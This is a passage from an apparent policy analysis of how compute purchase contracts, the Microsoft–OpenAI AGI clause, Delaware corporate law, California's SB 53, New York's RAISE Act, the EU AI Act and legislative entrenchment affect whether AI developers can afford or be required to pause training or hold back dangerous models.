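Some suppliers also invest in their customers and release the money in stages as new data centres open. The companies measure capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

On 22 September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. If the investment had been spread evenly, OpenAI would have received up to $10 billion per gigawatt, so delaying a gigawatt for safety reasons would also have delayed that funding.

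A letter of intent records what two sides plan to do but usually doesn't oblige them to do it. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the $100 billion investment "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Fortune, 2026). By 20 February 2026, the companies had replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, which eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) describes as a simpler structure. An ordinary share purchase gives OpenAI money to build with but no extra reward for finishing each gigawatt.

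OpenAI's deal with AMD, a rival chipmaker, is a signed contract. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms of a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, that it gave OpenAI on 5 October 2025. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first batch vests, meaning OpenAI earns the right to buy those shares, after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips. OpenAI earns the full amount only if it and its partners buy six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last batch. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them.

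OpenAI committed to buy only the first gigawatt. It can decline the other five, but would then give up shares that AMD offers as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases". OpenAI also loses any shares under the warrant that haven't vested by 5 October 2030. A three-month delay in 2027 might cost it no shares if it could catch up later, but the same delay in the summer of 2030 could cost it the last and potentially most valuable batch. AMD redacted the vesting schedule, so outsiders can't work out how much a delay would cost OpenAI at any given point.

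OpenAI earns shares under the warrant by buying chips, whether or not it trains models with them. It could meet every purchase milestone while using all of the chips to answer customers' questions, so it wouldn't lose any shares just by pausing training. It would lose shares if a halt to new data centres lasted long enough, and it might lose them if a halt alarmed investors and pushed AMD's share price below the warrant's targets.

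Anthropic has similar arrangements. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion over a decade on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and may invest up to $20 billion more. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Google and AMD tie part of their funding for Anthropic to its leases or to when their equipment starts operating.

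Another agreement penalises slow growth directly. Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, a chip company, at 9 percent interest. UA.News reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a 15 percent discount. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A long safety hold on a new model could trigger this increase automatically, unless the contract makes an exception for revenue lost to such a hold.

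### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A contract can also change the parties' rights when someone declares that a technical event has occurred. The best-known example concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) and lasted in various forms from 2019 to April 2026.

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had achieved AGI, using the definition in its charter. Microsoft could therefore pay for years of development and then have no right to the most valuable result. The two companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023, under which a system would count as AGI only if it could generate about $100 billion in profits.

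The original clause gave OpenAI a commercial reason to reach AGI and to declare it early, and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, though Microsoft (2025) noted that the payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

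The 2025 version included a limit on scaling. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. These thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. They were presumably meant to protect OpenAI's commercial position, but they show that AI companies can agree on a compute limit when one of them wants it enough.

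Microsoft and OpenAI said on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it hadn't changed, according to statements collected on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). They dropped the AGI clause on 27 April. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder, and neither date depends on what OpenAI's models can do.

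| Version | Who declares AGI | What the declaration changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no licence to the new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | The revenue share ends, as do Microsoft's rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Replacing AGI with fixed dates made sense for dividing money, since both companies mainly needed to know what they would receive and for how long. A fixed date would be a poor safety trigger, because a dangerous capability might arrive sooner. The expert panel is a better model. OpenAI accepted this outside check because Microsoft stood to lose billions from a premature declaration and could refuse to sign without one. When a company declares under its own safety framework that a model is below a capability threshold, the people who bear the risk have no similar power to insist on an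 outside check.

### What three months of halted training cost

A hypothetical developer owes $10 billion a year for computing capacity, uses half of it for training, and considers halting training for three months. It owes $5 billion × 3/12, or $1.25 billion, for the training capacity over those months whether or not it halts.

Suppose three months of training is worth $2 billion to the company because it brings the next model and its profits closer. If the company could stop paying for capacity it didn't use, halting for those three months would lose it $2 billion but save $1.25 billion, a net loss of $0.75 billion. Under a purchase commitment it saves nothing, so it loses the full $2 billion if the computers sit idle. The contract nearly triples the company's loss from halting, even though the model is no safer and the training is no more valuable than before.

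The company can reduce the loss by finding other work for the computers. Suppose each dollar of capacity it moves to serving customers earns $1.20 after other expenses, and its safety researchers can use 40 percent of the halted capacity for work worth as much as that capacity costs.

| What happens to the halted capacity | Value recovered | Net loss from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| It all stands idle | $0 | $2.00 billion |
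| Safety research uses 40%, and the rest is idle | $0.50 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Customers use half, and the rest is idle | $0.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Safety research uses 40%, and customers use 60% | $1.40 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Customers use all of it | $1.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| The contract lets the company stop paying | $1.25 billion | $0.75 billion |

If customers would take at least 83 percent of the halted capacity, the company would do as well as if it had no commitment. The commitment discourages a halt most when customers don't want the spare capacity, and a company in that position is probably already short of money.

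A short halt in training would probably leave few of Anthropic's computers idle, because the company could use them to serve more customers. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeds its available computing and that it runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 percent of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27 percent on serving paying customers. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, though additional customers might bring in less than this average.

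That may change as Anthropic's orders arrive. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company's five largest computing deals with stated amounts will together cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Unless customer demand grows as fast as the supply, a halt in 2028 could leave much more capacity idle than one in 2026.

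### Whether these bills have affected a pause

No public evidence so far shows that a computing contract has determined whether a company paused or for how long. OpenAI delayed its largest training run in August 2026 despite its commitments. Three weeks after putting its own commitments at $900.9 billion, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. It could afford the delay because it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it owed its suppliers over the following year. Six weeks of those payments come to roughly $8 billion, and Anthropic could still use the computers for other work.

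These cases show that companies can afford short pauses, but are weak evidence about long ones. They also leave out any pause that a company rejected because of its bills, since companies would be unlikely to announce such a decision.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash that its commitments require. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. The prospectus also said that the company might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic may therefore have to take extra precautions while it still needs revenue to rise quickly.

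In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu sees this as a governance problem, because Anthropic wants investors' money to build more autonomous systems even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and thinks it understates the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic announced a six-week delay five weeks after the first public filing, which supports his second point more than his first, though the sacrifice is a small one.

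The contracts may affect governments more than the companies' own managers. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. Its liability could reach about $43 billion.

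A regulator who ordered a long halt would then have to consider losses at Broadcom and its lenders as well as at Anthropic. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. As with the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, the more lenders and suppliers invest in the expectation that AI will keep expanding, the harder it becomes for a government to let the expansion stop.

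### Why suppliers want long contracts

Developers and suppliers have good reason to sign these contracts, even though they reduce a company's flexibility. Power plants, data centres and chip factories take years to build and then last for years, and few lenders will pay for one unless a customer has promised to use it. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times in ten.

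This is a stronger argument for promising to pay than for promising to expand on schedule whatever happens. The owner of a power plant needs the money and has little reason to care whether the computers train a new model or serve an old one. A contract could therefore guarantee the supplier's income while making a safety hold cheaper for the developer. For example, it could let the developer sublet capacity during a hold, or skip three months of payments and add three months at the end. It could also extend milestone deadlines by the length of the hold and exclude lost revenue from any test that triggers a higher interest rate.

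Suppliers would charge for these terms. A company that stopped training a dangerous model and sublet its chips might also help a rival train one, because the most likely tenant for a large block of AI chips is another AI developer. The contract could limit tenants to serving existing models, but the supplier would then have fewer potential tenants and would probably want a higher price.

Large contracts have also proved less rigid than they look. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American gas pipeline companies committed to buy gas from producers. They owed billions when demand fell short, but settled many of the claims for a fraction of the amount. AI companies have already changed several of their biggest arrangements.

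| Parties | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, as each of 10 gigawatts opened | $30 billion for shares |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Rights that changed when AGI arrived | Rights that run to fixed dates |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month, with a 90-day exit | About $3.1 billion a month, up to $120.5 billion |

OpenAI also lowered expectations for its own spending. In November 2025, Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The two periods differ, so the figures don't show how much OpenAI cut.

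Only Nvidia's plan shrank outright, and it had never been binding. Monthly payments under Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX more than doubled. No company gave safety as the reason for a change, but the changes show that a supplier will renegotiate even a very large deal when both sides see an advantage. A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is when it could ask for the right to suspend training without a penalty.

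## Giving the commitment legal force

Someone who relied on an AI company's safety framework usually can't sue when the company breaks it, because the company made that promise to nobody in particular. Several legal devices, listed here in rough order of strength, can give somebody the power to enforce a trigger.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | Usually nobody outside the company | The board |
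| Statement to customers or investors | Regulators, customers or investors, after the event | The company, for the future |
| Public-benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and shareholders |
| Contract with a shareholder | That shareholder | The company and that shareholder |
| Company charter | Shareholders | The board and shareholders, by a supermajority if the charter requires one |
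| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | The legislature |

The stronger devices also make mistakes harder to fix. A board can move a badly placed threshold within days, while a legislature may take years.

### Promises to customers and investors

A board that adopts a safety framework by an ordinary vote can repeal it the same way. While the framework is in force, an outsider's best legal claim is usually that the company misled people about what it was doing.

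A customer could insist on writing the developer's framework into its contract, but the customer would have to show that a breach caused it a loss. A bank that uses a model to write software loses nothing when the developer skips a biosecurity test, and the people a biological weapon would hurt have no contract with the developer.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements even when no single customer has lost much. It has used this power on privacy policies since the late 1990s. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order about its privacy practices. A published safety framework is similar to a privacy policy, but the commission has much less experience judging whether a company tested a model properly.

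Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added public investors to those who might have a claim against it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the company's registration statement was false or misleading on an important point. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law shelters many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. If a company told investors that it held back models until their safeguards passed a test, but was already releasing them without the test, investors could sue once the truth came out and the shares fell.

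Courts are more lenient about vague promises than about specific ones. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors whose chief executive had violated the company's code of ethics, because it regarded the code as aspirational. A federal court in Texas let BP's investors pursue claims about some specific statements on how far the company had carried out its safety programme before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. A lawyer who had read both decisions would advise an AI company to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

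Suits of this kind also come late and compensate the wrong people. They pay shareholders for a fall in the share price, so shareholders would have nothing to claim if a reckless release raised it. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so damages above that amount don't deter it any further. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

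### How far a board can bind its successors

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law gives a company's board the power to manage it, except where the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. This limits how far current directors can restrict the powers of future boards.

The leading case, *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), arose from a hostile takeover. Quickturn had a "poison pill", which makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. The bidder planned to replace the directors with people who would cancel the pill, so Quickturn's board adopted a rule preventing a newly elected board from doing so for six months if the sale would benefit whoever had backed its election. Delaware's Supreme Court struck down the rule because it deprived the new directors of their full power to manage the company. A board resolution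 that barred future boards from releasing a certain kind of model would probably meet the same objection.

Boards bind their successors with ordinary commercial contracts, including contracts for computing power. Contracts about who governs the company are more difficult. The investment bank Moelis & Company had an agreement with its founder that required his approval for 18 kinds of decision. In February 2024, a Delaware judge found most of these requirements invalid because they left the board too little power. The judge noted that Moelis could have achieved much of the same result through its charter.

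Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature reacted within months. Since August 2024, a company has been able to sign a contract with a current or future shareholder that restricts what the company does or requires someone's approval before it acts. In January 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the investor had sued too late.

An AI company could use the 2024 amendment to let an outside party enforce a hold trigger. It could sell one share to a safety nonprofit and promise the nonprofit not to release any model over a stated threshold until a named auditor had approved the safeguards. The nonprofit could then ask a court to stop a release before it happened, which is more useful than damages afterwards. The company and the nonprofit could still agree to cancel the contract, so the company would have to choose a nonprofit that didn't depend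 on it for money. No leading AI company appears to have announced such a contract.

A charter provision is harder to remove. The board must propose an amendment and shareholders must approve it, and the charter can require more than a simple majority. International Business Times reports that at Anthropic, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust elects most of the directors. If Anthropic put a hold trigger in its charter, a board with a trust-elected majority would have to propose removing it, and in practice the founders would have to vote for the removal.

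Technical thresholds go out of date too quickly to be written into a charter. The charter could instead contain the duty to follow the safety framework, along with the rules for amending it, and leave the thresholds to the framework.

### Public-benefit status and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which PitchBook (2026) describes as having a statutory duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, the directors must also weigh the interests of other people the company materially affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so at Anthropic's size $2 million worth is enough. But a court will defer to directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

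This status therefore protects a cautious board more than it restrains a reckless one. If shareholders object when directors hold back a profitable model, the directors can point to the company's mission. But directors can also defend releasing the model by saying that they weighed the mission and decided the benefits outweighed the risks.

International Business Times describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its board. The trust does not enforce any rule about models. The board keeps its discretion, but people with less to gain from a release can choose most of its members. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

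Anthropic's share structure contains a precise trigger, though it concerns voting power. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days in the company that holds the founders' share, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then redeems the share for nothing, so the founders' control ends about 18 months after their number falls below three. Because anyone can count founders and days, it was easy to write a condition that nobody will later need to interpret.

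OpenAI has accepted a different outside check, from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They agreed not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025 after it made several commitments to them. One was that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had left it to the full board to reverse management's decisions. Unlike an ordinary reader of a safety framework, an attorney general has the standing and the staff to pursue a broken commitment of this kind.

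### What the AI laws enforce

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to comply with their published frameworks. Each framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether a model has crossed them and applies safeguards. The developer must review it every year. When Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, it listed further duties: to publish a summary of risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and to confidentially disclose summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

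The law enforces whatever triggers a company has set for itself for holding back a model. It doesn't set a capability threshold or itself require anyone to hold a model back. A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could change a threshold and release the model the next day, before publishing either.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.56 billion, so the company took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. An official finding that a company broke its own framework would probably hurt it more than the fine, because investors and customers could cite the finding in lawsuits.

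New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The prohibition would have been a hold trigger set by law, although the meaning of "unreasonable" was open to much dispute. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, lowering the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropping the prohibition. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

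Illinois has added an audit law. Audits help because, under the California approach, an attorney general may never learn that a company skipped a test unless an employee reports it. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't do much if the framework commits the company to very little.

The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to stop. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by training compute, to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what its model can already do. The developer also sets trigger points for lighter evaluations during development, such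 as a date, an amount of compute or a planned increase in access. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must not proceed as planned and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The developer still proposes the tiers and judges whether the risks are acceptable, but it must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, whose staff can challenge it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, 3 percent is about $138 million. A developer can decline to sign the code, but it must then show another way that it complies with the act.

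### Whether enforceable promises get weaker

A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework can avoid them by following the framework or by writing a weaker one. Suppose a strict framework has a 10 percent chance of leading to a penalty, because the company might miss a test during a rushed launch, and a vague one has a 1 percent chance. The vague wording then saves the company an expected $90,000 if the penalty is California's maximum of $1 million, and about $12.4 million if it is $138 million. Neither saving is large for a company of Anthropic's size, but the vague wording also protects it from investor lawsuits and bad publicity.

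Frameworks were vague before any law enforced them, so vague wording alone doesn't show that a law caused the vagueness. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects criticisms of the early frameworks, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon in OpenAI's. Pistillo also cites British government advice that different observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. A regulator needs such agreement to prove a violation.

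On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework and became the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company kept. The 2026 versions of that policy say that Anthropic will use separate documents to address legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" what the policy covers.

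A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that the state is less likely to enforce. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its general promise to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. If that promise appeared only in the scaling policy, California's rules on compliance and notice may never have applied to it. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk still applies to the scaling policy, but openly withdrawing a promise isn't a false statement.

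The compliance framework and the scaling policy may also differ for innocent reasons. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2025, its scaling policy had no formal capability threshold for cyber offence, so the enforceable framework is broader in that respect. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires some of this breadth, and a company may reasonably want to keep its own policy short.

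The existence of two documents is therefore only weak evidence that the promises are weaker. A better test is whether the enforceable document says that Anthropic will not deploy a model under stated conditions, or only explains how the company will decide. Anthropic's summary uses the second kind of language, which would make a violation hard for a regulator to prove. It describes how the company assesses threats and its "approach to mitigations".

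Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to write weak commitments by leaving less of the wording to the company. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies list "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Frameworks and later laws could then adopt the list by reference. This would make the condition the same for every company and easier to check, though each company could still write a weak response unless the law set a minimum for responses too. The second draft of the EU code moved in this direction when it called for risk tiers comparable across companies "where possible", but the final code lets each company define its own tiers.

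### Why one legislature can't bind the next

California's legislature can repeal SB 53 by the same kind of vote that passed it. English and American lawyers have long held that one legislature may not bind its successors. Ohio passed a law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, but later moved the seat. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that the state was free to do so.

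In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), Posner and Vermeule argue for abandoning this rule. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority in both houses to repeal the ban. The law must protect the two-thirds requirement in the same way, or a later bare majority could repeal the requirement first and then the ban. They think such laws could be useful. For instance, a government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that a bare majority could not repudiate the debt.

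They answer the democratic objection by arguing that every legislature restricts later ones. Lawmakers could keep bicycles out of a park by replacing its smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority might be unwilling to pay for new paving. Nobody thinks this is unconstitutional. Levinson and Sachs (2015) likewise find only an "uneasy case" for policing formal entrenchment while ignoring arrangements that are just as hard to reverse in practice. Still, a majority that cares enough can buy new paving, whereas a two-thirds rule could block a cheap change that most people wanted.

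Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, feared that special interests would use entrenchment to lock in favours that would burden later generations. He also thought Posner and Vermeule's case was incoherent because they never settled whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. They had argued that a later law could be illegal even if no court would strike it down. That may be right as philosophy, but someone relying on an entrenched hold trigger would need a court to stop the release.

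Without a court to enforce it, the restriction depends on the people it restricts to uphold it. Posner and Vermeule call the US Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate a classic entrenchment, because the Senate's rules also protect it from change by a simple majority. Senators have since got around that protection. Kysar (2019) recounts in *Dynamic Legislation* that simple majorities ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominees in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

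A milder, more practical protection is a clause like the one in the National Emergencies Act, under which a later law overrides the act only if it names the act and states that it is overriding it. Congress can still repeal the act by a simple majority, but it has to do so openly. A similar clause in an AI law would make it harder for a lobbyist to slip an exemption into a long budget bill. However, the Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress can override such a clause by implication if its intention is clear enough.

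Contracts can also make it expensive for the government to change its mind. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy institutions that took over failing ones. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the new law but held the government liable for breaking its contracts. Similarly, if the government contracted to compensate a developer for holding back a model, a later Congress could cancel the arrangement, but the government might have to pay damages.

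Strong entrenchment would suit AI thresholds poorly even if courts allowed it. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues that entrenchment keeps successful changes small. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) adds that when any change takes a lot of effort regardless of its size, an outdated law needs a major change to make the effort worthwhile. A capability threshold may need to move a long way within a year, but a supermajority rule would tend to permit only a small adjustment. Entrenching the duty to have a threshold would do less harm than entrenching the number itself.

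### Laws that act on a stated event, and laws that expire

A legislature can pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified event happens later. Supporters then don't need to assemble a new majority during a crisis, and opponents need one to stop the law.

The triggering event needs a precise definition. Before 2022, several American states had abortion bans ready in case the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*. Texas's law was to take effect 30 days after the court's judgment, a formal document that usually follows the opinion by several weeks. The court published its opinion on 24 June 2022 and issued its judgment on 26 July, so the ban began on 25 August. If lawmakers had written only "when the court overrules *Roe*", lawyers could have argued about whether that meant the June opinion or the July judgment.

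Kysar calls laws that adjust automatically to outside measurements "dynamic legislation." Congress already ties tax brackets to inflation and some unemployment benefits to a state's unemployment rate. She suggests that the Environmental Protection Agency could report indicators such as temperature and sea level, which would feed into an index that automatically tightened or loosened the requirements on polluters. The agency would measure the indicators but not choose the response, so a new president would have less room to reverse the policy.

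An AI law could work the same way. Once an agency certified that any model had passed a named test, stricter security and release rules would apply to every model that passed it. But Kysar thinks the approach works best where good numerical measures exist, because legislators must decide so much in advance. Statisticians have long experience measuring inflation, whereas developers saturate some tests of dangerous capabilities within a year or two.

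A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing a law takes effort. He traces the idea to the founding of the United States. The Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton thought this would force Congress to reconsider regularly, in public, whether the country needed an army.

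Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they first respond and will know more later. Kysar (2011) doubted that such sunsets give lawmakers more information or flexibility, and some evidence supports her. In a later article, she reports that 35 states introduced sunset reviews of their agencies and that most observers judged the experiment a failure, because the reviews were costly and did little to dislodge interest groups. Congress also gave many tax breaks an end date so that it could check whether they worked, then renewed them year after year.

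*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* finds that the renewal of a temporary law depends on how acceptable key legislators find the permanent policy that would replace it, not on the temporary policy itself. Suppose Congress passed a three-year law imposing a waiting period on new AI models. If no rule would replace the law when it expired, developers who disliked the waiting period would only have to block renewal. If a stricter rule would replace it, such as a requirement for government approval, the same developers would have a reason to negotiate.

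### The American automatic budget cuts

Since 1985, Congress has tried several times to force itself to control the deficit. These attempts are a good test of whether a legal trigger stays in force once complying with it becomes painful, because the legislators it restricted could change it whenever they agreed to.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly limits on the deficit, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than a set margin, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes, with exceptions such as Social Security. The Act had the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, determine the cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled this role unconstitutional because it gave executive power to an officer whom Congress could remove.

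The act included a fallback in case this happened, under which Congress could approve the cuts by an ordinary vote. Congress did so for the first round of cuts, worth $11.7 billion. In 1987, it gave the job to the president's budget office and postponed the deadline for a zero deficit to 1993. An American AI law would face the same constraint. Its drafters might trust Congress's auditors more than an agency that answers to the president, but the auditors could only advise on a hold, not order one as an executive agency could.

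Lawmakers soon learned to bring the forecast within the limit without reducing the deficit. For example, they moved a military payday a few days earlier, into the previous budget year. When a recession began in 1990, meeting the limits would have required cuts that hardly anyone would accept, so Congress replaced the limits with spending caps and a rule that new measures must pay for themselves. In 1993, when the limit should have reached zero, the deficit was about $255 billion. Kysar reports that the pay-for-itself rule never led to automatic cuts either, partly because Congress found ways around it.

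The Budget Control Act of 2011 had more effect. It gave Congress until January 2012 to agree on $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction, and otherwise imposed automatic cuts on defence and domestic spending. Its supporters expected the threat to produce a deal, because each party would lose something it valued. Congress failed to reach one and delayed the cuts by two months, and on 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered about $85 billion of them.

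Posner and Vermeule called the 1985 act a "pseudo-entrenchment", since any later majority could raise the limits or repeal them. Kysar accepts that it didn't bind Congress legally, but thinks Posner and Vermeule overlooked the burden of having to act to prevent an outcome nobody wanted. The events of 2013 support both points. Most members of Congress disliked the cuts, and a majority could have repealed them at any time. The cuts still took effect, because the two parties couldn't agree on what to do instead.

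Congress then gave relief first to people who could make themselves heard. In April 2013, the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within about a week, Congress passed a law letting the aviation agency move up to $253 million to keep the controllers at work. Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children, lost about 57,000 places that year and got no similar relief. Four larger deals followed, each covering two budget years.

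| Law passed in | Budget years | Spending restored |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | $63 billion |
| 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | $80 billion |
| 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | $296 billion |
| 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | About $320 billion |

The automatic cuts were worth about $109 billion a year, so by 2018 Congress was restoring more money than the cuts removed. Congress partly paid for the deals by extending the less visible cuts, mainly to payments for Medicare, the health programme for older people.

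Kysar thinks automatic spending cuts are almost impossible to design well. If they are too mild, lawmakers accept them instead of making a deal, as happened after 2011. If they are too harsh, lawmakers evade or repeal them, as they did with the 1985 limits. A hold on a dangerous AI model avoids part of this problem because it reduces the danger directly and doesn't have to be painful to work. A legislature should therefore design the hold to burden the developer as little as safety allows, for example by letting it keep selling its older models.

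But politically, a hold would be more like the delayed flights than the lost preschool places. A few rich companies, their investors and some of their customers would lose money immediately, and they would know which law had caused it. The people it protected would be spread across the population, and most would never learn that they had been in danger. The companies could ask Congress for an exemption within a week.

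## Amending or withdrawing a commitment

A company can change its own safety framework whenever its board agrees, but to get relief from a law it has to persuade a legislature. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, but that promise was gone by the fifth.

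### The promise and its early revisions

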